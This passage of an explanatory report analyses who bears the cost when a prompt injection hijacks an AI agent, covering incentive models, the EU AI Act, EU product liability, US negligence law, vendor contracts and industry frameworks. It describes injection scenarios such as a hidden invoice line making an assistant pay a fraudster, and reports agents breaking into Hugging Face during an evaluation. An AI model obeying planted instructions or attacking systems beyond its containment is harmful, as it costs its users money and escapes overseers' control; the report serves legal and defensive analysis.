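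The last weak point is the assumption that someone will pay for the training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to AI and concludes that a rule shielding any party from losses gives that party a reason to under-invest. A developer may still have a commercial reason to invest. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows this by modelling a market in which one provider serves several competing firms. Only the firms bear the losses when something goes wrong, but they will pay the provider higher fees for a model that causes them fewer losses.

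In Tsoy's model, safety comes from training examples. A firm collects

k = max(0, K − n^ρ)

examples of its own. *K* is the total it wants, *n* is the number the provider has collected, and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general examples transfer to the firm's task. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's. A firm that wants 150 collects the other 50 itself. If the provider collects 40,000, the firm collects none. Since the provider's work helps every firm, the provider may do all of it when there are many firms, much as in the worked example.

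But the developer pays for training before it negotiates fees, and then receives only part of the benefit. In the worked example, training costs $10 million and saves the deployers $90 million, so the developer would need to recover at least 11% of that saving in fees to break even. Tsoy finds that the developer may therefore invest too little, even though the firms would collectively be willing to pay for more. The developer invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the token, as is common for API access. Tsoy limits the model to everyday safety failures whose frequency falls smoothly with more training data. It doesn't cover attackers who look for the remaining gaps, so it is a better guide to incentives than to amounts.

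If developers under-invest, legal duties on deployers may not be enough to make up for this, even if they lead deployers to demand better models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that weak rules which apply only to the specialists who adapt a model can reduce safety overall. Tsoy's model doesn't produce this effect, and Tsoy attributes the difference to simplifications in how Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. Because the two models give different results, neither is a firm basis for policy, and neither implies that rules for deployers alone would solve the problem.

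### Four hard cases

Anyone can change a model whose weights are open, so the developer-first argument loses the premise that only the developer can. Resistance that the developer trains in before release still reaches everyone who downloads the model. After release, nobody can repair every copy, and if the download is free, customers pay no fee that could fund better training. A deployer with $20,000 a year at stake could hardly afford to train the model itself, but a cloud host that runs the same model for 1,000 such customers could. If the host spent $200,000 on training that halved their losses, it would save them a total of $10 million a year. That host has taken over the developer's economic role and would struggle to maintain that prevention is entirely the customer's job. A host that only resells access to a closed model cannot retrain it, though it can still offer a shared filter.

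Responsibility is harder to assign when a deployer fine-tunes a closed model. In Tsoy's model, a firm's own training can only add to the provider's, but real fine-tuning can also undo some of the provider's training. If the contractor's fine-tuning raised the firm's expected loss from $2,000 back to $20,000, the contractor would have caused the increase and would be the only party able to avoid it cheaply, by using better examples. Yet the contractor may not know that fine-tuning can do this. The developer that sells the fine-tuning service does know, or should, and could run a standard set of injection tests on every customised model at little cost. A sensible division based on what each party knows would have the developer warn the contractor and supply the tests, and the contractor act on the results.

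When a developer runs its own agent, the deployer-first and developer-first positions both make the same company primarily responsible, and it can't blame another supplier for a gap between the layers of defense. The user has less opportunity to test the product than a contractor with API access would. Combining the roles doesn't by itself change the company's incentives. If the user bears the loss from a fraudulent payment, the company risks only its reputation and future sales, just as it would if it sold the model to somebody else.

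Every position has trouble with a malicious third-party connector. Suppose the firm installs a bank connector that a criminal wrote. Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can both run harmful code and inject instructions through the text it returns. The developer's training of the model may help against the injected text, but it can't help if the connector uses the firm's bank password to make a payment without involving the model. The criminal could have avoided the harm most easily, but nobody can expect a criminal to take care.

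Honest but careless suppliers fit Varian's weakest-link case better. An attacker who can enter through any of eight connectors will choose the least secure one, whose supplier may have very little to lose. Varian found that such systems become less reliable as more parties join. The contractor can respond by installing fewer connectors and giving each one a narrow, revocable credential.

The argument from scale also applies to inspecting connectors. If a proper inspection costs $4,000 and 1,000 firms each commission their own, they spend $4 million to learn what the operator of a shared directory could find out with one inspection. According to Frontier Model Forum, some developers already route connections through directories of vetted tools, while letting customers add others, which customers can try in a sandbox before giving them real data. A directory operator that vets a connector should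 therefore be responsible for the quality of the inspection, including after updates, since a criminal could submit a safe version and change it later. If the contractor installs a connector from outside the directory, the contractor becomes responsible for inspecting it.

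## Legal liability when an injected instruction causes harm

The party best placed to prevent a fraudulent payment may not be the one that has to cover the loss. Suppose the hidden line in the invoice works and the assistant pays $20,000 into the attacker's account. The attacker owes the money back but has usually disappeared with it. Whether the firm can recover from anyone else depends on where it is and what kind of harm it suffered.

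No court is known to have decided who must pay for harm from a prompt injection. Two overviews of AI liability from June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) and *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), cite no such case. An unreported or very recent judgment could exist, but for now lawyers have to apply general rules.

### Regulatory duties under the EU AI Act

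The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for companies that make or use AI systems. Authorities can fine a company for a breach, but the victim gets none of the money. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, directs fines imposed by the EU's AI Office into the EU budget. A breach can still help a victim who sues under other laws.

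The EU AI Act's terms differ from the usual division between developers and deployers. Under *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A deployer under the Act is only a user, while security writers also use the word for companies that build applications.

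| Party | Probable role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Company that trains the model and sells access | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Contractor that sells its own assistant to many firms | Provider of an AI system |
| Contractor that builds an assistant for one firm to run under the firm's name | Supplier to the provider |
| Firm that commissioned that assistant | Provider and deployer |
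| Firm that bought a finished assistant | Deployer |
| Firm's owner, using an assistant at home | Neither |

So the firm could be a provider without having written any code. But most of the duties relevant to prompt injection apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists some of these systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Paying suppliers' bills doesn't seem to fall into any of these categories, so the invoice assistant is probably not high-risk.

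David C's example of a hidden line in a CV is different, because a tool that screens job applicants is a standard case of high-risk AI. The firm could create such a tool by accident if it pointed its general-purpose assistant at a folder of applications, because this would change the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Under *Article 25* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the firm would then take on a provider's duties.

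One of those duties describes resistance to prompt injection fairly well, although the Act doesn't use the term. *Article 15* on the AI Act Service Desk requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must cover inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so both training and limits outside the model should count towards compliance.

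Article 15 requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but sets no maximum attack success rate. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare how often attacks succeed. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes calibrating requirements such as robustness and cybersecurity to how severe and uncertain the risks are. On that approach, a 2% failure rate might be acceptable in a tool that sorts applications for a person to read but unacceptable in one that rejects applicants by itself.

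Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

These duties fall on the provider of the finished system, which often can't change the model. Article 25 therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or components, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools, such as a volunteer who publishes a mailbox connector, are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models must make such an agreement even if they release the weights for free.

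A related duty applies when someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, as the firm did with the CVs. The original provider must then give the new provider targeted access for testing and tell it about known limitations and failure modes, which could include how often injections succeed against the system. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be made high-risk, and many companies may find it easier to include such a clause than to share their test results. Under the amendment, breaching either of Article 25's information duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

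*Article 26* of the AI Act, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, sets separate duties for deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. None of these duties requires the recruiter to test the tool against injections. Oversight may also achieve little if the overseer approves requests as readily as the testers in Anthropic's study did.

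The companies that train the largest models also have duties, but these fit prompt injection poorly. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk from highly capable models that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely through the value chain. Providers of these models must conduct adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model's cybersecurity. *Recital 115* on the AI Act Service Desk, one of the Act's explanatory notes, mentions leaks, theft, unauthorised release and circumvention of safety measures. Most of these concern the model itself being stolen or released. One stolen payment of $20,000 is clearly not a systemic risk, but a single attack text that worked on every copy of a popular assistant might be.

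Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them. Articles 15, 25 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A private company's system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reported that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on responsibilities in the value chain and on when a modification counts as substantial.

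### Defective products in the EU

A separate law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), covers compensation for harm from defective products. Victims must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive replaces a 1985 one under which the status of software was uncertain. It explicitly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

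The new Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. An assistant that a contractor first sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules until someone substantially modifies it, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as new. A software update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification.

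EU countries have until the same day to write the Directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Victims sue under that national law, so they need to check what their own country has enacted. If a country misses the deadline, victims generally can't enforce the Directive itself against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

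#### Which losses count

The firm's claim for its $20,000 under the Directive would fail however bad the assistant was, because only natural persons can claim. The Directive also excludes "pure economic loss", meaning a financial loss that doesn't follow from injury or from damage to property or data. A self-employed plumber is a natural person, but the plumber's claim would probably still fail because the loss is purely economic.

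| Result of an injected instruction | Compensation under the Directive |
|---|---|
| The firm's assistant pays a fraudster | No: company claimant and pure economic loss |
| A plumber's assistant pays a fraudster | Probably not: pure economic loss |
| An agent deletes the plumber's business records | No: data used for professional purposes |
| An agent deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, for the material loss, if the product was defective |
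| The same, but the family has a free backup | Usually not: no material loss |
| An agent leaks somebody's private email | No: other laws cover privacy |
| An agent turns off a family's heating and the pipes burst | Yes, if the product was defective |

The Directive treats data more strictly than other property. It can cover damage to a laptop used both at work and at home, but not to a file used for both. Since prompt injection mostly threatens money, business records and confidential information, the Directive excludes most of the harm that companies worry about. Companies can still bring any claims they have under contract or national negligence rules.

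#### Whether a model that can be fooled is defective

Suppose the firm's owner uses a commercial assistant at home, and an injection in an email leads it to delete the family's photos. The owner can bring a claim, and the main dispute would be whether the assistant was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider circumstances including how the seller presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and how exposed it was to cyberattacks.

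A developer might respond that nobody could expect perfect resistance, because every model sometimes follows an injection and the developer has published its own model's failure rates. Relying on the published rates is a weak defense under the Directive, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The point that every model sometimes fails is stronger, because the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make another one defective. The owner therefore couldn't win merely by pointing to a rival model with a lower attack success rate.

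The assistant as a whole would be harder to defend in court than the model inside it. A model that follows one injection in 500 may be about as good as anyone can build. But a company that lets an assistant permanently erase photos, with no recycle bin or confirmation step, has chosen a dangerous design when a safe one was cheap. We don't know how courts will weigh this.

The owner normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the defendant refuses or has broken a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only has to show that a defect was likely. The Directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, so a victim wouldn't lose just because they couldn't explain why a model followed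 a hidden instruction.

#### Model developers as component makers

The assistant's seller and the model developer can both be liable. When a manufacturer builds another company's defective component into its product, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then divide the cost. A hosted model probably counts as a component, because the Directive includes digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. But the developer is liable only if its component was defective. If the fault lay entirely in the permissions, only the seller would be liable.

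Liability for a defective connector depends on who chose it. A seller that authorises a connector, or presents it as part of the product, shares responsibility for its defects. Making it possible to install other connectors doesn't count as consent to them. If the owner added a defective photo connector that the seller hadn't authorised or presented as part of the product, the claim would be against the connector's maker.

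Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive unless its maker supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A contractor that builds a product on a model released by volunteers would therefore be liable for the model's defects and would have no claim under the Directive against the volunteers. It is less clear whether a large company's free release of model weights counts as commercial, since the company may earn money from related services.

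#### The attacker, updates and modifications

If a product is defective because of a vulnerability, the manufacturer is no less liable when a third party, such as an attacker, exploits that vulnerability. The victim's own negligence can reduce the manufacturer's liability, for example if the victim fails to install a security update.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise after sale while the software is still under their control. They can't escape liability for damage that a missing security update would have prevented, unless they supplied the update and the owner ignored it. The developer of a hosted model installs updates itself, so it can't blame the customer for failing to install one. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and rely on whoever runs the old one to switch.

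A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Unless a specific safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee and creates or changes a hazard or increases the risk.

Fine-tuning that weakened a model's resistance to injection would increase the risk. But a developer that sells a fine-tuning service can hardly claim that it never foresaw customers changing the model's performance. It has also authorised the change, and the Directive treats authorised modifications as within the manufacturer's control. The contractor would still be liable as the assistant's manufacturer, but the developer would have trouble using the fine-tuning to avoid liability for its own part.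 With open weights, however, it isn't clear whether a licence that permits modification amounts to consent to each modification.

#### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough to discover the defect. EU countries may restrict this defence for particular kinds of product.

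The defence is unlikely to work for prompt injection because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the weakness, not on whether anyone could have fixed it. Researchers have described the weakness publicly since 2022, and developers measure it before every major release. The defect is the model's tendency to follow planted instructions, so it would not help a developer to show that nobody could have discovered the exact text that exploited it. A developer who argues that nobody can build a model that resists everything would have to make that argument when disputing what safety the public is entitled to expect.

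The Directive also bars companies from limiting or excluding this liability by contract, and bars countries from capping it.

### Negligence in the United States

In the US, state law governs most claims of this kind. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that everyone in California is responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the victims brought the injury on themselves. If the firm sued its contractor for negligence, it would have to show that the contractor owed it a duty, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

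Foreseeability would be the easy part to prove. A contractor that builds an agent to read strangers' documents can't plausibly claim that a malicious document was unforeseeable, and neither can a developer that trains its models to resist such documents.

The defendants would next argue that the attacker caused the loss. American courts have sometimes held that a third party's later, deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. But they generally don't when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, states this principle in section 449. For example, a caretaker whose job is to keep thieves out, but who leaves the building unlocked, can't avoid liability for a theft by blaming the thief. The contractor that let an assistant pay any account named in any invoice is in much the same position.

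The developer is less directly connected to the loss. It could argue that it sold a general-purpose model with published weaknesses, and that the contractor then connected the model to a bank account without a supplier list. A second company's carelessness doesn't automatically excuse the first, especially if that carelessness was foreseeable. But a jury that hears both sides may well put most of the blame on the contractor.

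Most states would let the jury divide fault by percentage. If the jury found the firm 30% at fault for ignoring the contractor's advice to set a spending cap, the firm would normally recover $14,000 of its $20,000 claim. Some states bar a claim once the victim's share of fault reaches about half.

#### Known failure rates and reasonable care

Published attack success rates can help either side. They prove that the developer knew injections would sometimes succeed, and that a contractor who read the system card knew too. But reasonable care doesn't require perfect safety, so this knowledge alone doesn't make either of them negligent, just as a car maker isn't negligent merely because it knows that some of its cars will crash.

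American judges sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm without it, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

B < P × L

This test comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* and assumes a precaution that would prevent the whole loss. If a precaution only reduces the loss, its cost should be compared with the expected saving. In the earlier example with Opus 5, the firm's expected loss was about $2,100 a year. A cap of $2,000 per payment would save about $1,900 a year, assuming one payment per successful attack. If the cap cost $200 a year to run, leaving it out would look careless even with one of the most resistant models available. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the cap would save about $29,000 a year.

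A low failure rate is therefore a poor excuse for a contractor that skipped limits that were easy to add. Relying on that rate would be even riskier if the contractor had never tested its own assistant.

A claim against the developer needs more evidence, because the firm has to identify something the developer should have done. The firm could cite a rival model's lower rate of successful injections, but benchmark figures from different developers are often not comparable. It could also cite the developer's next model, since a large improvement suggests that the older model could have been better. However, US federal courts and most states don't allow a plaintiff to use improvements made after the harm to prove negligence. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs.

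Existing safeguards are more promising evidence. Suppose a developer protected its own office assistant with injection probes but didn't offer them to a contractor using the same model through the API. The contractor could argue that the precaution was plainly feasible. The developer's best answer would be that it documented the difference and that the contractor could have added its own safeguards. A developer that kept quiet would be worse off, because it would have known about the danger and warned no one. This gives developers some reason to publish their failure rates, even though plaintiffs can quote them.

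#### Product liability and the economic loss rule

In the United States, injured parties may also have a claim under product liability law. PYMNTS, summarising an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, lists three likely allegations: that an agent's design was defective, that it lacked adequate safeguards, and that the developer failed to warn users about its limits. The firm also cautions that conduct which seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are established. Courts haven't settled when software by itself counts as a product.

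In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design is defective has to show a reasonable alternative. CaMeL would be a weak alternative to propose for a general-purpose agent, because it leaves so many harmless tasks unfinished that a defendant could argue nobody would buy the product. A payment tool that pays only suppliers on file is a much better alternative for the invoice assistant, because the firm could still pay its ordinary bills.

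Even a firm with good evidence would face the economic loss rule, which generally prevents a plaintiff from recovering a purely financial loss through negligence or product liability and leaves it to rely on its contracts. The rule can apply even when the two parties have no contract with each other. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost because of a leak from a gas storage site.

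A fraudulent payment doesn't injure anyone or damage anything, so the economic loss rule would probably defeat the firm's negligence claim against the developer, and perhaps its claim against the contractor too. Exceptions vary by state. Some courts make them for special relationships, professional services or misrepresentation, so a contractor that falsely promised that its assistant was immune to injection would be in a weaker position. The firm might also argue that money taken from its account is stolen property rather than just an economic loss, but it couldn't count on winning.

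American and European law therefore reach a similar result for the typical business victim. When an injection empties a company's bank account, the company's recovery depends mostly on the contract, whereas an injection that causes physical harm can lead to claims against several companies.

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis by the California Legislature gives the example of an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient, where a defendant might otherwise argue that nobody is liable because the system acted independently.

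This changes little in an injection case. The contractor can't say that the assistant decided by itself to pay the wrong account, but it can still make the stronger argument that a human criminal deliberately caused the payment. AB 316 lets defendants argue about causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was more at fault. It also preserves other defences, which would include the economic loss rule. Because it treats developers, modifiers and users alike, it doesn't help a court divide the loss between them.

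### Federal policy: lawsuits instead of rules

The White House has said it would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that holding creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, citing Bloomberg). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new regulation.

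That policy works only if victims can win their lawsuits. The invoice firm would struggle to recover a purely financial loss from the developer, so the threat of a lawsuit would give the developer little reason to train a safer model. According to Stanciuc, legal experts also doubt that current law is adequate. It doesn't clearly divide blame between a model's developer and the business using the model, and the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting alone. In an injection case the attacker clearly has intent, but the hacking law would then apply only to the attacker and not to the companies that have money to pay damages.

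Stanciuc also reports that members of Congress have proposed filling some of the gaps. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable if it didn't reasonably restrict its models' hacking capabilities. The bill seems to have little bearing on the invoice assistant, which can pay a fraudster without any hacking skill. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer then couldn't defend itself by showing that its failure rate was the lowest in the industry. The firm could use this rule only if "harm" included purely financial losses. Both were still proposals in October 2026.

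The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has described agents in terms that fit prompt injection poorly. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, objected to the idea that an agent can "break loose" and follow its own will. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) recounts his argument that an agent is a tool, and that nobody asks what to do about a tool that did what someone told it to. Ferguson added that when companies had described systems as acting beyond human control, audit trails later showed that the systems were carrying out instructions.

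In a prompt injection, the agent carries out a stranger's instruction, so if liability followed the instruction, only the fraudster would be liable. Hennis, who runs a training business in AI governance, extends the idea from instructions to control, so that the developer answers for the design and its declared limits, and the deployer for the tasks it assigned, the accounts it connected and the supervision it arranged. That division makes more sense for the invoice assistant, although it goes well beyond what Ferguson said.

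His remarks were not a rule or formal policy. Ferguson also raised the possibility that the agency's existing authority to act against businesses for not disclosing data breaches might reach AI developers too. If it did, a developer that concealed a serious injection weakness might face more risk from the agency than one that disclosed the weakness but failed to fix it.

### What existing cases can and can't settle

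Courts have started to decide who is liable for what an AI system says. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. In June 2026, according to the security expert Schneier, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the facts themselves. He concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it binds a company to contracts that its human agent signs.

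These rulings are useful analogies when an injection harms an outsider. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the firm's assistant email false bank details to a customer, who then pays the fraudster. Like Air Canada's passenger, the customer reasonably relied on a message from the company's own system. A customer who typed the injection, like the one who talked a dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a car for $1, would have a much weaker case.

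The analogies don't help the firm recover its own money. Making the deployer liable to outsiders doesn't settle whether it can then claim from the contractor or the developer. The German court's reasoning could have some influence here, since a seller of assistants might argue that the firm could have checked each payment. But Google's users were reading public search results, and a court may be less sympathetic to a business that clicks "approve" on its own payments.

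Two American cases concern agents more directly. In one, the court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of personnel software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The court did not find Workday liable, but PYMNTS notes that vendors, and not only employers, could now face direct liability.

In March 2026, another court temporarily barred an AI shopping agent made by Perplexity from logging in to users' Amazon accounts. The users had given permission, but Amazon had not. By June the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, a firm whose assistant uses its bank's website might need the bank's permission as well as its own. Neither case involved an attacker who planted instructions.

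Lawsuits over attacks that agents carried out themselves raise a different issue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. By September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

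California alleges that the agents did this without an outsider hijacking them. OpenAI both trained and ran the agents, so the court won't have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer, or decide whether a third party's crime broke the chain of causation. A ruling on what counts as adequate containment could still matter to the contractor, because a company that gives an agent access to a bank account also has to decide how tightly to confine it.

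## Who pays in practice: frameworks, contracts, insurance and incidents

The firm would not easily recover its $20,000 under European or American law, so who pays depends mostly on companies' own arrangements. Industry frameworks assign tasks, contracts limit what a customer can claim, and insurance sometimes covers part of the remaining loss.

### What CoSAI's framework assigns

CoSAI's framework, which its governing board approved in May 2026, divides an AI system into five layers (business use, information, application, platform and model) and names eight kinds of actor that work on them. For prompt injection, the most useful part is a table showing who is responsible for each kind of text that reaches the model. Responsibility depends on how much of the system the customer runs itself.

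| Text the model receives | Customer runs the system on rented infrastructure | Customer builds on a managed platform | Customer buys a finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request or data | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Tool-calling prompts | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
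| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The invoice assistant probably belongs in the middle column, because the contractor built it on a model that somebody else hosts. Indirect injections usually arrive in retrieved documents, the one entry marked "shared" despite CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component. The framework doesn't settle which row an emailed invoice belongs in, so the firm's supplier of agent software could argue that it is the user's data, which would make the customer accountable for it.

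Accountability also shifts with the agent's independence, which CoSAI grades from 0 to 5. If the firm's owner approves each payment, the assistant is at level 2. The application developer is then accountable for the assistant's behaviour and has to build the approval step. If the assistant pays by itself and refers only exceptions to a person, it is at level 4, and the provider of the agent software shares accountability with the application developer. The firm still has to define what the assistant may do.

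CoSAI explicitly leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and governance policy. It advises organisations to write the consequences of a failure into their contracts with each vendor. If accountability also determined who pays, the contractor would have an odd incentive to give the assistant more freedom, because doing so could reduce its own share of the costs.

The framework could still affect who pays, through the records it asks each party to keep. It asks model providers for model cards and adversarial test results, and application developers for safety tests and proof that a person can override the agent. Developers should also test the override quarterly at levels 2 and 3, and the kill switch monthly or after each deployment at levels 4 and 5. After a bad payment, a contractor without these records would struggle to show that it had taken care.

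### What the developers' contracts cover

A small firm normally accepts a developer's standard terms. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud differ in wording, but all three put nearly all the cost of an injection on the customer. In the last two rows of the table, an indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's legal claim.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
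| Promise about quality | The service materially matches its documentation | None: "as is" | Disclaimed as far as the law allows |
| General limit on what a customer can recover | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Outsiders' claims that the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Its applications, its content and its breaches of the agreement | Its inputs and its breaches of use rules | Its data, its applications and its breaches of use rules |

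The OpenAI column follows the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists a January 2026 version with the same limit and the same kind of indemnity. The Anthropic column follows Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas says took effect in June 2025. The Google column is less certain because its general terms come from ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the October 2026 version and a clause that ConductAtlas quotes separately.

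None of the three indemnities would cover the firm's fraudulent payment, because no third party is making a claim against the firm. The indemnities cover claims such as a publisher's that the model's output copies a book. Google Cloud describes its two indemnities for generative AI, one for the training data and one for the output, as covering claims of this kind.

OpenAI's agreement comes closest to addressing prompt injection directly, although it doesn't use the term. OpenAI accepts no liability for customer or third-party content, including any security failures that content causes. An invoice with a hidden instruction fits the description of third-party content that causes a security failure well.

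The firm could also have to indemnify the developer. Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the assistant email false bank details to one of the firm's customers, who then sues the developer. OpenAI's contract requires the firm to cover claims related to the applications it builds. Anthropic's requires it to cover claims related to its inputs, which arguably include the invoice because the firm's software submitted it. Anthropic makes an exception to the extent that a claim arises from its own breach of the agreement or violation of law. In both contracts, the liability limit of 12 months' fees doesn't apply to indemnities, so the firm could owe the developer far more than it could recover from the developer.

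#### Agents and trial features

Newer terms explicitly cover AI agents. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of its always-on "dots" and related features are responsible for those agents' actions and for transactions made on their behalf. They must also provide suitable oversight, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank. The section contains no exception for agents hijacked by a third party. ConductAtlas recorded these terms on 30 September 2026. In October, Google Cloud extended its use restrictions, and the customer's indemnity for breaching them, to AI agents.

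OpenAI both develops and deploys dots, but the contract leaves the user responsible for the payment. Local law may override some of these terms, especially for consumers.

Customers have even less protection when they use beta features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower, and OpenAI's agreement excludes liability for them. If the contractor uses an agent feature in beta, the firm takes on more of the risk when the developer has the least experience of how the feature fails.

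#### What a limit of 12 months' fees means

If the firm pays the developer $1,200 a year, it would normally recover no more than $1,200 of its $20,000 loss, or 6%, even if it proved that the developer had broken the contract. The limit depends on how much text the model processes, but the loss depends on how much money the assistant can spend, so a firm whose assistant handles a few very large invoices would have especially poor cover.

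The limit also weakens the developer's incentive to train. In the earlier example with 5,000 deployers, training cost the developer $10 million a year and saved the deployers $90 million. Suppose each deployer pays $1,200 in fees and, without the training, would lose one $20,000 payment a year. If every deployer recovered the $1,200 maximum, the developer would pay out $6 million. Training would prevent nine-tenths of the losses and save the developer $5.4 million, about half of what the training costs. Most claims would fail, so the actual saving would be much smaller. A developer that trains heavily against injection must be doing it mostly for other reasons, such as attracting customers.

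OpenAI's agreement lifts its liability limit for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's has no such exception, but its limits apply only as far as the law permits. Both companies also send disputes to private arbitration, which produces no binding precedent and often no public decision. Arbitration may be one reason there is so little case law on injection, and it could keep case law scarce even if such disputes become common.

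Companies that sell protection against injection are wary of guarantees too. Mick McNeil's startup, Deliverance AI, sells agent controls to banks. He told Constantin (2026) that no vendor could honestly promise to catch every injection (*Deliverance AI's CEO says no agent platform can stop every hijacking*). His product therefore limits each agent's tools and data and can require a named person to approve important steps. He has an interest in presenting the problem this way, but developers' published failure rates support his claim.

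The firm has more room to negotiate with its contractor. It could require the contractor to give invoices to the model in the role meant for untrusted data, allow payments only to suppliers on file, and repeat the attack tests whenever the developer replaces the model. It could also tie the contractor's liability to the assistant's spending cap. If the cap were $10,000 a week, a liability limit of $10,000 would cover the most the assistant could spend in one week, and a contractor who wanted less liability could lower the cap.

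### Whether vendors pay for reports of injection

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. It affects who bears the burden of a flaw, because when a vendor rejects a report, its customers remain exposed to a weakness they often can't fix, and the researcher goes unpaid.

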